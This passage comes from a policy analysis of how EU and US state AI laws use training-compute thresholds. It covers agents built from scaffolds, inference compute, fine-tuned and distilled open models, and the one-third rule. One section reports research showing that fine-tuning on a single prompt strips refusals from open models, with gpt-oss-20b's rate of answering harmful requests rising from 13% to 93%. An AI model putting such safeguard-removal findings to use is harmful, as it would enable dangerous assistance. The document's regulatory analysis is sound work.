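- On July 23, Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act, which they had developed as part of the same framework, according to the Office of Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026).
- In September, Senate negotiators had a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws, as reported by Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.
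- On November 19, three House members released an outline of the SAFE AI Act, which would set safety requirements for frontier AI. In the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling", so states could adopt stronger rules.

The sponsors therefore disagree about whether a federal law should replace state protections or add to them. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Congress doesn't appear to have enacted any of these proposals by early December, so the state laws remain valid for now. By its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it.

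### How many models cross each line

There is no official count of the models above each threshold, because many developers don't publish their training compute. The best public estimates come from the research organization Epoch AI. Its list of models above 10^25 FLOP stops in mid-2025, so the number is now higher. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) covers the other two thresholds, and *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from the research center GovAI, contains a longer forecast for the EU threshold.

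| Line | Use | Models so far | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | EU indication of a general-purpose model | At least 324 by May 2025 | |
| 10^25 | EU presumption of systemic risk | 33 by mid-2025, with 22 more uncertain | 103 to 306 by the end of 2028 |
| 10^26 | Frontier model in California, New York and Illinois | The first known was Grok-3, in February 2025 | About 30 by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030 |

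The forecasts are rough. Epoch AI's alternative scenarios range from about 10 to about 80 models above 10^26 at the start of 2027. They cover only "notable" models, such as those with record performance or many users, and count a model and its later fine-tuned versions as one. Even the current count of models above the EU's lower threshold, 10^23, is a minimum, and it isn't a count of general-purpose models, because some of the models are narrow.

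The 33 models trained with more than 10^25 operations came from about a dozen developers, including Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and ByteDance. A regulator could know each of these developers individually, but it is harder to imagine a regulator knowing everyone who might assemble an agent.

### What legislators gain by counting compute

According to Recital 112 of the AI Act, providers can tell before training ends whether a general-purpose model will exceed the compute threshold, because training takes considerable planning, including reserving computing resources in advance. They can't be as sure of the model's abilities, so a law that depended on test results might leave them unsure of their duties until the model was ready for sale.

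An inspector with access to a company's records can also check the number. One of the two formulas uses the design of the model and the other uses the chips and the time, so a false report would need false figures for both. Hiding a training run would also be difficult, because the 10,000 chips in the example would draw about 10 megawatts for a month and the company would have to rent or buy them from a supplier.

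Training compute is much harder to verify from outside the company. Epoch AI labels only nine of its 33 estimates "high-precision". Its likely range for Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in 2025, is 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 operations, so the public couldn't tell from that estimate whether the model was a frontier model under California law. Compute is therefore checkable in the sense that a regulator can demand the records. SB 53's instruction to look for definitions that others can verify suggests that the California legislature wasn't satisfied with this.

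A high threshold also spares most startups, universities and hobbyists, because they will never train anything with 10^26 operations. They can establish this without hiring a lawyer, which makes the test easier to apply than most others in AI law.

### How closely compute tracks capability

These advantages matter little if compute is a poor guide to what a model can do. Epoch AI considers compute a useful proxy because models trained with more of it tend to score better on benchmarks. Its own attempt to use this relationship shows roughly how loose it is.

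When developers published too little to calculate training compute, Epoch AI estimated it from benchmark scores. It tested this method on models whose compute was known, and the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. That error is modest compared with the hundredfold gap between the EU's two thresholds, so compute separates small models from very large ones quite well, but it is much less reliable near a threshold. Qwen-2.5 72B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, took 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP to train, but its scores were typical of a model trained with 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU's higher threshold.

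Even this test somewhat favored training compute as a predictor of scores. Epoch AI compared models of broadly similar efficiency, because developers keep getting better results from the same amount of computing. It also left out "reasoning" models such as OpenAI's o1, which work through a problem at length before answering, because their scores may relate to training compute differently. It thought the smaller versions, o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini, were probably trained with fewer than 10^25 operations. Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, further weakens the link between training compute and performance.

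Compute thresholds may also miss specialized models. Epoch AI searched for publicly disclosed models in biology, audio generation and game-playing trained with more than 10^25 operations and found none. A biological model that could help design a pathogen might therefore be far below every threshold, and small changes to the thresholds wouldn't change that. A model trained only on biological data also might not be a "foundation model" under California or New York law, whatever its size.

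As training runs grow, the fixed thresholds will also cover models that are further behind the largest ones. In its median scenario, Epoch AI assumes that the compute used for the largest training run grows 4.6-fold each year. At that rate, the largest run in about 18 months would use ten times as much compute as the largest today. Epoch AI concludes that regulators will have to either cope with a large number of models or raise their thresholds.

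Whether legislators should raise or lower the computing thresholds depends on whether they want to regulate the most advanced (frontier) models or any model above a fixed level of danger. Growing training runs are a reason to raise a threshold meant for frontier models. But if developers need less computing each year to reach a given level of ability, models as dangerous as those regulated last year will soon fall below the old threshold, which is a reason to lower it. SB 53's annual review is explicitly about frontier models, so it is more likely to lead to a higher threshold.

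Defenders of thresholds can fairly reply that compute only determines which developers must examine their models, not which models are dangerous. On that view, some mistakes are acceptable as long as regulators can correct them. The EU's design is better here because a provider can contest the presumption and the Commission can designate a smaller model. California and New York have no equivalent procedure for an individual model.

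Neither design deals with abilities that a model gains from the software around it, which adds nothing to the model's training compute.

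## Agents built by adding tools and software to an existing model

A four-person company might rent a large language model, write a scaffold that lets it run code and browse the web, and sell the result under its own name as an office agent. The size-based laws take no account of that work, although several studies have found that a scaffold can greatly change what the same model achieves.

### The same model in different scaffolds

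In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), Davidson and colleagues estimated that most of the techniques they surveyed, including tools and better prompting, raised test scores by at least as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would have. The models they studied are long out of date. Newer studies keep a current model fixed and change only what surrounds it.

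Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran five models in three scaffolds on 139 questions that involve browsing, reading files and reasoning over several steps. One scaffold was a plain loop, one divided the work among a planner, an actor and a rater, and one made the model write a plan first. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy differed by 28 percentage points between the best and worst scaffolds, or by 14 points if runs that hit a software bug are counted as failures rather than left out. The gap for GPT-5.5 was only 6 points.

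The plain loop did worst with Opus on these questions, but it also had somewhat different tools, so its design may not explain the whole gap. The distinction hardly matters to a regulator, because the company in the example supplies both the loop and the tools.

The gaps are similar in coding. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Have Converged*, compared results that developers submitted to SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 real software problems. When the same model appeared in more than one scaffold, its best and worst scores were typically 15.6 points apart. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved between 168 and 317 of the problems across nine scaffolds. Changing the model inside a fixed scaffold typically made a difference of 12 points. The comparison wasn't an experiment, and some teams probably worked harder on their submissions than others. Even repeat submissions of the same model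 and scaffold typically differed by 5.4 points.

*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports a similar result from a smaller test of four scaffolds on 15 simulated customer-service tasks. GPT-4o solved ten of the tasks with its best scaffold and six with its worst.

Scaffolds may matter less as models improve, but the evidence is mixed. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet's coding scores ranged from 33.6% to 53.6% across a set of scaffolds, while those of Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 ranged only from 73.2% to 77.6%. Some of this narrowing is probably because the test leaves strong models less room to improve. Starace also predicted smaller gaps for more capable models, but on the harder questions, the strongest Anthropic model gained the most from the more structured scaffolds.

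A regulator who has seen a model's results in one scaffold can't assume that they hold in another. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% in each of two scaffolds, but the outcomes differed on 12 of the 39 tasks. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) measured how closely model rankings from different scaffolds agree, on a scale where 1 means complete agreement. Their results ranged from 0.15 to 0.85, depending on the test.

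A new scaffold does not always help, either. *AgencyBench* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.5 did 20.5% better in its maker's own scaffold than in a general-purpose one, though the comparison used only ten scenarios. The small company's agent could easily be worse than the one its supplier sells.

All of these studies compare one scaffold with another. Adding a scaffold to a model that has none is a more basic change, because a model can't delete files without a way to run commands.

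### More computing after training

The company can also let its agent work for longer on each task. Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how much this helps by keeping the scaffold fixed and raising the limit on tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, found these average gains:

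| Test | Usual limit (tokens) | Raised limit (tokens) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The mathematics result comes from only 12 problems. In half of the runs, the researchers told the models whether each answer was right. This feedback made a clear difference on Humanity's Last Exam, and an ordinary user often can't provide it.

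The effect was larger on hacking tasks. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, the best models with 2.5 million tokens had an 80% success rate on tasks that take a skilled person about 2 hours. With 50 million tokens, they had the same success rate on tasks that take about 14 hours. AISI also tested models on a simulated network attack that would take an expert around 20 hours, and none finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

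The arithmetic shows how much computing the training thresholds leave out. At about two operations per weight for each token, a model with 100 billion weights that processes 10 trillion tokens for its users needs

2 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 2 × 10^24 FLOP.

An agent that processes 50 million tokens in a task uses about 10^19 operations, a millionth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Running 200,000 such tasks would take about 2 × 10^24 operations. That is a third of what it would take to train the same model on the same amount of text, and none of it counts as training.

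Ord's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that computation during use could make a model below a training threshold as powerful as the models above it. *Beyond Training* (2026) suggests that, with such computation, 10^24 operations of training might be enough for an ability that would otherwise need 10^26, though these figures are an illustration, not a measurement. Ord also notes that many techniques eventually stop helping, and further progress then takes real research.

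AISI's results give some support to both sides. Scores on the hacking tasks were still rising at the highest token limits, while those on the medical test leveled off early. But newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones did, so giving every model a larger budget would widen the gap between them. A training threshold may therefore still identify the strongest models reasonably well, but it is a much worse guide to how capable a model below the threshold can become.

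### Where the company stands

Nannini and colleagues treat the rented model and the agent built on it as two separate regulated objects. For the four-person company, this works out as follows, assuming that it fine-tunes nothing and consistently excludes the EU's listed high-risk uses in its sales materials:

| Law | The company's role | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules on systems | Provider of an AI system | Bans on certain practices, and transparency duties |
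| EU AI Act, rules on models | None, because it only uses the model | No duties |
| California, New York and Illinois frontier laws | None, because it trained no model | No duties |
| Texas's AI law | Probably a developer | Bans on developing AI for certain harmful purposes |
| Colorado's 2026 act | Developer only if it markets or sets up the agent for covered decisions | Documentation duties in that case |
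| California's AB 316 | Possible defendant | Can't argue that the agent caused the harm autonomously |

The European Commission says that complying with the EU's bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting vulnerable people may require safeguards in an agent's design. But neither ban would require a company to check whether its agent deletes the wrong files.

Other EU laws close only part of this gap. Nannini and colleagues conclude that general product safety rules probably don't apply to software sold on its own. The Cyber Resilience Act does apply to such software, but it concerns protection against attackers, not damage an agent might do in normal operation. It also may not cover an agent offered only as a web service. Revised product liability rules, due to take effect in late 2026, explicitly cover AI, but they help people only after something has gone wrong.

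### Whether the model's maker has already done the work

A defender of the current laws could reply that the company needs few duties because the model's maker must already test the model with tools. The best support for this is the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Its safety and security chapter describes how makers of models with systemic risk can meet their duties under the AI Act. Signing is voluntary, and makers that haven't signed can show compliance in another way.

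The chapter covers models and not systems, but it repeatedly refers to what people build around a model. Signatories must consider other software that might foreseeably contain the model, as well as the computing power available when it runs. The list of possible sources of systemic risk includes access to tools, access to other AI systems and low human oversight. The most specific rule, in Appendix 3.2, concerns how signatories test:

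- They must get at least as much out of the model as the relevant kind of attacker could.
- They must match the way they expect people to use the model, for example with "equivalent scaffolding and/or tool access".
- To decide what to expect, they look at products planned or considered for the model. They also look at products that already use similar models, if they know of them and can't rule out a similar use of their own.

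This makes the reply fairly strong for the agent in the example. A loop with code execution and web access is about the most predictable addition to a language model, and several large developers sell one themselves. A signatory that tested its model without such a loop would be ignoring the code. Developers already do some of this testing. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a comparison of eight companies by an AI safety advocacy group, records the use of flexible token limits in tests of hacking ability.

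The reply is weaker if the company rents a smaller model. The European Commission says the safety chapter is relevant only to a "small number of providers of the most advanced models". The chairs who led the drafting assumed about 5 to 15 providers, according to their statement in *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the text. The maker of a model below the threshold has to supply documentation but normally doesn't have to test for systemic risk, even if people build very capable agents with it.

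The chapter also covers only very large-scale harm. Every signatory must assess the risks of mass-casualty weapons, loss of control, large cyberattacks and harmful manipulation of many people. A model's maker could assess all four perfectly without considering whether an office agent might wipe one customer's accounts.

### What the maker can foresee

Developers cannot test a model with scaffolds that do not exist yet. A year after the model's release, someone might connect it to a laboratory's ordering system or find a much better way for 50 copies to share a job. The developer's original tests might still be a good guide, but two scaffolds produced different results on 12 of 39 tasks, which suggests that they might not be.

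The code deals with this problem mainly through safety margins and updates. Signatories have to allow for the possibility that a model's abilities will improve after the assessment, or that tests missed some of what it could already do. They also file a report on each model with the EU's AI Office, including their assumptions about how others will build on it. They have to update that report if new tools, more computing power when the model is used, or new products seriously undermine the case that the risks are acceptable. For their most capable models, they normally have to file a new report at least every six months.

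However, an update depends on the maker finding out. The code requires signatories to monitor their model inside products that they provide or use. For other companies' products, signatories can choose methods such as watching software repositories or talking to the people affected.

A maker that rents out its model, however, may be able to see some of what customers add to it. In Bolin's account of Codex, the scaffold sends the model a list of available tools with every request. If the small company's agent works the same way, the maker's servers receive descriptions of its tools. Contracts or privacy law may limit how closely the maker can examine these descriptions, and they don't reveal everything. For example, a tool called "run query" could be connected to a test database or to a hospital's records. But the maker could still notice that customers were giving its model a new kind of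 tool. The maker of an open-weight model doesn't receive these descriptions, because other people run the copies.

Even with a demanding code, it is hard to make the model's maker responsible for the agent's permissions, because the small company decides what the agent can access and its customers may expand that access. The maker can influence either of them mainly by refusing service.

### When a new part makes a new system

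The company will keep changing its agent after the first sale. Under Article 3(23) of the AI Act, a change is a "substantial modification" if the provider didn't foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or changes the purpose the system was assessed for. A high-risk system needs a new assessment after a substantial modification.

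The definition has little effect on an agent that isn't high-risk, because such an agent never had a conformity assessment. The company can give its office agent a payment tool without needing one. If it adds a use on the EU's list of high-risk uses, the agent becomes high-risk regardless of the size of the technical change.

For a high-risk agent, such as one that ranks job applicants, each addition needs its own answer:

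- **A tool.** A calendar connection that only books interviews probably doesn't affect compliance. A web search that looks up applicants can change the accuracy of the ranking, so it is a substantial modification unless the provider planned for it.
- **A memory.** Storing a recruiter's preferred date format is harmless. Storing which applicants the recruiter liked, and using that for later rankings, could introduce bias that the original tests never measured.
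- **A sub-agent.** One that converts résumés into a standard layout changes little if it works reliably. One that questions applicants by chat and scores their answers affects the ranking directly.

The answer depends on what the addition does and what the provider assessed beforehand. This gives providers a reason to describe future changes as broadly as possible. A provider might list 200 tools in its first assessment and later claim that it had foreseen all of them. Nannini and colleagues take the stricter view that the provider must have foreseen the behavior, tested and documented it, and assessed its risks. That seems the better reading, since an inspector can't learn from a list alone whether the agent is still accurate.

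A related rule in Article 43(4) covers high-risk systems that continue to learn. *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (2026) explains that changes to these systems don't count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. The paper proposes an agent for credit decisions that can change its own scaffold but not its model. A gate accepts or rejects each proposed change and records the decision before any change goes into use. An inspector could use these records to trace how the agent reached its current form. A system may or may not "learn" in the Act's sense when only its scaffold changes, but the records would be useful under Article 3(23) either way.

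### Agents that change while they run

An agent can change without anyone deciding to change it. Nannini and colleagues (April 2026) distinguish three situations. If an agent chooses from a documented list of tools, or looks things up in a database as planned, it is behaving as its provider assessed it. If it updates its model's weights from data it encounters in use, and the provider didn't test for this, it may have undergone a substantial modification. The hardest situation is drift, when an agent's behavior gradually moves away from what the provider assessed. For example, it might build up memories that alter how it behaves, or combine permitted tools to do a job that nobody had considered.

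Under the Blue Guide, the EU's guidance on product law, a software update makes a new product if it changes the product's functions or performance in a way the original risk assessment didn't anticipate, if it also changes the hazard or raises the risk, and if someone then puts the changed product on the market or into service. This test works for an update that arrives on a specific date. As Nannini and colleagues point out, drift in an agent's behavior has no such date, and an agent that changes while a customer is using it may never be sold again.

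It can also be unclear who is responsible for a change. Suppose the hiring agent's rankings shift because a recruiter has corrected it every day for a year. Whoever substantially modifies a high-risk system can become its provider, so someone could argue that the recruiter's employer is now responsible for a conformity assessment. A court would probably resist that argument, since the employer was only using the product as intended. Responsibility would then have to stay with the original provider, who may not know that anything has changed.

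Nannini and colleagues recommend that providers save regular snapshots of an agent's tools, memory and rules, measure its behavior against the original assessment, and set limits beyond which a new assessment begins. This is sensible, and saving snapshots takes little more than good record-keeping. They also conclude that providers can't currently put a high-risk agent on the EU market if its drift can't be traced, because they couldn't show that it still met the requirements. The reasoning is persuasive, but the EU has postponed those requirements for listed uses to December 2027, so the conclusion doesn't yet apply to those uses.

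How much agents drift in practice is unclear. Nannini and colleagues rely on Rath's *Agent Drift* (2026), which describes behavior getting worse over long interactions among several agents, even though no model's weights change. Rath's evidence comes from simulated workflows, so it shows that drift is plausible but not how common it is in products on sale.

### California's vetoed definition

California came close to a law that expressly covered models with software around them. SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024, applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. It also had a category called "covered model derivative", which included four things:

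- an unmodified copy of a covered model
- a copy that someone had modified after training by means other than fine-tuning
- a copy that someone had fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10^25 operations
- a copy that someone had combined with other software.

The last item describes an assembled agent fairly well, if its model is large enough. A lawyer for the four-person company might object that the company has no copy of the model, which stays on its maker's servers, but the maker has a copy and the scaffold is connected to it.

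The company still wouldn't have had a developer's duties, because those fell on whoever trained the covered model or fine-tuned one on a very large scale. The category mattered because the model's maker would have had to take reasonable care to prevent both its model and the derivatives from causing critical harm, such as mass casualties or cyberattacks on critical infrastructure costing at least $500 million. The bill excluded harm from combined software if the model hadn't materially contributed to the software's ability to cause it.

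This would have made it harder for a maker to ignore other companies' scaffolds, though the maker would have had the same difficulty predicting those scaffolds as signatories of the EU's code have. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. He objected that it selected models by cost and size, when smaller, specialized ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a system operated in a high-risk setting. SB 53, which California passed a year later, has no category for derivatives.

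## Open models that someone else has fine-tuned or distilled

A small group can download an open-weight model, train it for a few more days and post the new version. The original developer did nearly all the training and may not know the group exists. The group may have removed the model's refusals, so that it now answers questions about making poisons. Legislators in the EU and California wrote provisions on later training, but whether the group has any duties is clear only from a close reading.

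### The EU's one-third rule

Recital 97 of the AI Act states that people can fine-tune a general-purpose model into a new one, but the Act doesn't specify when the person who does this becomes the new model's provider. This matters because, according to the European Commission, the rules on models impose duties only on providers.

Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models, a "downstream modifier" (someone who changes a model independently of its original provider) becomes a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative criterion is that the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the modifier doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for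 one without.

Modifiers who become providers have duties only for what they changed. They must document the modification, adopt a copyright policy for the data they added and publish a summary of that data. But if the original model had systemic risk, the Commission presumes the new one does too, and modifiers take on the heavier duties for that class.

Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) notes that the one-third rule applies only to those who modify someone else's model. The Commission had considered a stricter rule for original providers. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, the preliminary version would have treated a provider's modification of its own model as a distinct model if the modification used more than about 3 × 10^21 FLOP.

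### A worked example

Take an open-weight model with 100 billion weights, trained on 15 trillion tokens. By the usual formula, its training took

6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 FLOP,

which is just under the EU's threshold for systemic risk. A start-up then fine-tunes the model on 10 billion tokens:

6 × 10^11 × 10^10 = 6 × 10^21 FLOP.

That is 0.07% of the original compute. To pass one third, the start-up would need to fine-tune on more than 5 trillion tokens. With the same chips as in the earlier examples, at $2 an hour each, the fine-tuning costs about $8,000, while reaching one third would cost about $4 million.

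| Extra training tokens | Extra FLOP | Share of original | Significance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 6 × 10^21 | 0.07% | The start-up is not a provider |
| 56 billion | 3.3 × 10^22 | 0.4% | Fallback line, if the original compute is unknown |
| 1.7 trillion | 10^24 | 11% | The model's total compute reaches 10^25 |
| 5 trillion | 3 × 10^24 | 33% | One-third line |

The number of weights does not affect the percentages, because it appears in both calculations and cancels out. The European Commission chose a relative threshold mainly for this reason. Training on a given set of data takes more compute for a large model than for a small one, so a fixed threshold could cover a modification to a large model but not the same modification to a small one. The Commission also wanted to avoid discouraging people from modifying small models.

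The argument works for the number of weights but not for the amount of data. If the original developer had trained on 30 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion, the start-up could have added 10 trillion without becoming a provider. It isn't clear why training the original model on more data should make the same later changes less significant.

The fallback line is also about 90 times lower than the normal one in this example. Anyone who downloads the model can count its weights, so which line applies depends largely on whether the start-up can find or estimate the amount of training data. Modifiers therefore have a good reason to estimate it, but whether a fine-tuned model has a provider could still depend on what the original developer published.

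If the start-up trains the model on between 1.7 and 5 trillion more tokens, probably nobody would have to treat it as having systemic risk. A developer who starts from existing weights has to include the compute behind them in the total, so the modified model would be above 10^25 FLOP. But the start-up's extra training would still be below the one-third threshold, and the original provider didn't do that training. The Commission could reply that taking a model past 10^25 FLOP is itself a significant change, which seems sensible, though the guidelines don't address the case.

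The European Commission's guidelines also do not settle what happens when a modifier makes several smaller changes that together use a third of the original model's training compute. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) advises modifiers to keep a running total. If five unconnected firms each add a tenth, the changes total half of the original compute, but no single firm reaches a third.

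The Commission admits that few modifications may currently meet the criterion. It calls the rule "primarily forward-looking" and expects more modifiers to become providers as they use more compute.

### How little training it takes to change a model

Much less training than any of the amounts in the table can make a model dangerous. Russinovich, Cai and colleagues (2026) found in *GRP-Obliteration* that training on a single prompt could undo the safety training of 15 open models while largely preserving their usefulness. On one test, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b went from answering 13% of harmful requests to answering 93%.

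Adding a dangerous skill is usually harder than removing a refusal, because the model may have to learn something new. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built models with 6.9 billion weights and kept text about biological threats out of the training data. These models substantially resisted later training on up to 300 million tokens of such text, more than ten times what earlier safeguards had withstood. Still, training a model of that size on 300 million tokens takes only about 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP, or less than nine hours on one chip. The filtered models could also use dangerous information included in the prompt, which an agent's scaffold might add through a search tool.

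Some evidence, however, suggests that fine-tuning has limits and that much depends on what the original model could already do. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models, its researchers trained one to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that this version was still weaker than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company rated below its "High" level of risk. But this finding applies to a 2025 model, and developers have since released stronger open models.

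Together, these studies suggest that compute is a poor measure of how much a modification changes a model's risk, especially when the modification removes safeguards. The Commission's actual test is whether a modification significantly changes a model's systemic risk, and a start-up could make such a change with less than a millionth of the compute that the Commission treats as a sign of one.

It is uncertain whether the Commission would then treat the start-up as a provider. Orrick notes that compute isn't the only criterion that could show a significant change, which fits the word "indicative". But the European Commission's *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances, specifically when" they use more than a third of the original compute. A small company that relied on this sentence could reasonably complain if the Commission later took a broader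 view.

### The case for leniency

Most fine-tuning is harmless. A university might teach a model to read medieval handwriting, or a law firm might teach one its house style. Neither is likely to have staff who can write technical documentation for a regulator. The European Commission defends its high threshold by saying that the "vast majority of developers" can build on existing models without an excessive burden. A much lower threshold would also produce a lot of paperwork about harmless models, and people who strip a model's safeguards to commit crimes probably wouldn't file it.

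Another argument for leniency is that the original developer is better placed to deal with the risk. The Commission justifies full duties above the one-third threshold partly because the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such a large modification will affect systemic risk. This implies that the provider can foresee the effect of smaller modifications. That is plausible for safeguards, since a developer that publishes a model's weights should expect someone to remove its refusals. The developer can test a version without refusals before release, as OpenAI did, and needs to do so only once, however many people later modify the model.

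This is a good argument for models with systemic risk, whose providers must assess such risks. It doesn't apply to the model in the example, which was trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP. At that level, neither the original provider nor the start-up normally has to test for systemic risk.

### Who is responsible below one third

The AI Act and the guidelines do not specify who must keep a model's documentation accurate after a small modification. Orrick reads them as implicitly leaving this to the original provider, unless the modifier markets the model under its own name or trademark. That exception could matter because people who post fine-tuned models commonly rename them. But it comes from the Blue Guide, which covers products in general, and it would largely defeat the one-third rule if the Commission applied it to every renamed model.

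Orrick reads the Act as requiring the original provider to describe changes it may not know about, because the Act doesn't require modifiers to report them. It suggests that providers use contracts to make modifiers report changes promptly, allow audits and compensate them for fines. This could work for a company that licenses its model to 20 known customers, but it is hardly practical when anyone can download the model anonymously. Strict terms could also cause the developer to lose its open-source exemption.

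CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) points out that the rules on who becomes the provider of a high-risk system still apply. If the start-up puts its fine-tuned model into an agent that ranks job applicants, it can't avoid the high-risk rules by showing that it used only 0.07% of the original compute.

### What the open-source exemption removes

The AI Act partly exempts providers of openly released models because, according to recital 102, these models support research and growth and are already fairly transparent. The exemption removes three duties:

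- keeping technical documentation for the authorities
- giving documentation to companies that build on the model
- appointing a representative in the EU, if the provider is based elsewhere.

Providers still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data, because publishing a model's weights reveals little about its training data or how the provider complied with copyright law. The exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk.

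To qualify, a model's provider must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, and the license must let people access, use, modify and redistribute the model without paying. The European Commission lists several terms that disqualify a license, including a ban on commercial use and a requirement for extra permission once a product has a certain number of users. The provider can charge for optional support but can't offer the model only on a paid platform.

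The Commission allows proportionate safety terms that restrict use in areas with significant risks to public safety, security or fundamental rights. It is less clear whether a license can forbid removing safeguards, because the passage on safety terms concerns how people use the model, while the guidelines describe modification as a right to make alterations freely. A cautious developer might therefore leave out such a ban to protect its exemption. That would be unfortunate because, although the ban might not stop many people, it would give the developer grounds to ask a website to take down a copy without the safeguards.

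The Commission expressly permits a fine-tuner to alter an exempt model and sell the result under a closed license. If the fine-tuner uses less than one third of the original model's training compute, it has no duties as a model provider. Because of the exemption, the original provider never had to write the documentation that a customer might want to consult.

### When the original provider is abroad

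A model's provider has duties under the AI Act wherever the provider is based, as long as the model reaches the EU market. A company in Singapore that uploads a model's weights to a public website for download in the EU has placed the model on that market. Its duties don't pass to someone who fine-tunes the model just because the company is outside the EU.

The result can be different if the company releases the model only outside the EU and clearly and unequivocally excludes its distribution and use in the EU, including its use in products meant for the EU. If a four-person firm in Estonia then builds an agent on the model and sells it in Estonia, the European Commission would consider the firm the provider of both the model and the agent. The firm would have to document training it took no part in and, if the model had systemic risk, assess and reduce that risk.

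Without this rule, a model could be in use across the EU with no provider. But the rule combines strangely with the one-third rule. The Estonian firm has full duties although it changed no weights, while the start-up that fine-tuned a model with no disclaimer has none. The firm probably couldn't use the open-source exemption either, because a license that excludes a whole region doesn't let everyone use the model freely.

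Enforcing these rules against distant developers will take time. The EU's AI Office gained its enforcement powers on August 2, 2026 and sent model providers its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Commission can order a provider to recall a model, but a recall can't reach copies people have already downloaded.

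### Distilled models

A distilled model, called the "student", learns from the outputs of another model, called the "teacher". The student can gain some of the teacher's abilities with far less training. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained an open model with 32 billion weights on 1,000 worked solutions from Google's Gemini. The training took 26 minutes on 16 chips and roughly doubled the model's score on a test of competition mathematics. At $2 an hour for each chip, it would have cost about $14.

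The European Commission doesn't count the teacher's training as part of the student's. When a provider checks whether a student has systemic risk, it adds only the work of generating the teacher's answers, which count like any other synthetic data. Suppose a teacher with 500 billion weights, trained with 10^26 FLOP, writes 100 billion tokens for a student with 30 billion weights:

- Generating the text takes 2 × (5 × 10^11) × 10^11 = 10^23 FLOP.
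- Training the student on it takes 6 × (3 × 10^10) × 10^11 = 1.8 × 10^22 FLOP.

Together these add about 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP to the compute used in the student's earlier training. This total excludes the 10^26 FLOP used to train the teacher, although that training made the teacher's outputs useful to the student.

Counting all of the teacher's training compute toward the student would also be a mistake. Every small model distilled from a very large one would be presumed to have systemic risk, including models that run on a phone and are much weaker than their teachers. If another company trained the teacher, the student's developer also may not know how much compute was used.

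New York's RAISE Act, as the governor signed it in December 2025, instead defined two kinds of frontier model. The first was trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million. The second was made by distilling a frontier model at a compute cost above $5 million (DLA Piper, 2025; Future of Privacy Forum, *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart*, 2025).

Under the same assumptions about chips, $5 million pays for about 3.6 × 10^24 operations, so the clause could cover models trained with less than a twentieth of the main threshold. It excluded cheap projects like *s1* and most academic work. Its drawback was that someone would have to prove where the student model's training data came from. That is easy when a company distills its own model and keeps records, but harder when a developer collects text from the internet, much of which is now written by AI models.

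The 2026 amendment to New York's RAISE Act removed the distillation clause along with the cost figures. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) describes the amended act and California's SB 53 as having "identical scopes", apart from a few qualifiers in the New York act. According to Morrison Foerster's summary, the definition still counts later modifications to an earlier foundation model. But a student is normally a separate model, not a modified copy of its teacher, so the teacher's compute probably doesn't count. The student would then be outside both laws unless its own training exceeds 10^26 operations.

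### Does a fine-tuner become a frontier developer in California?

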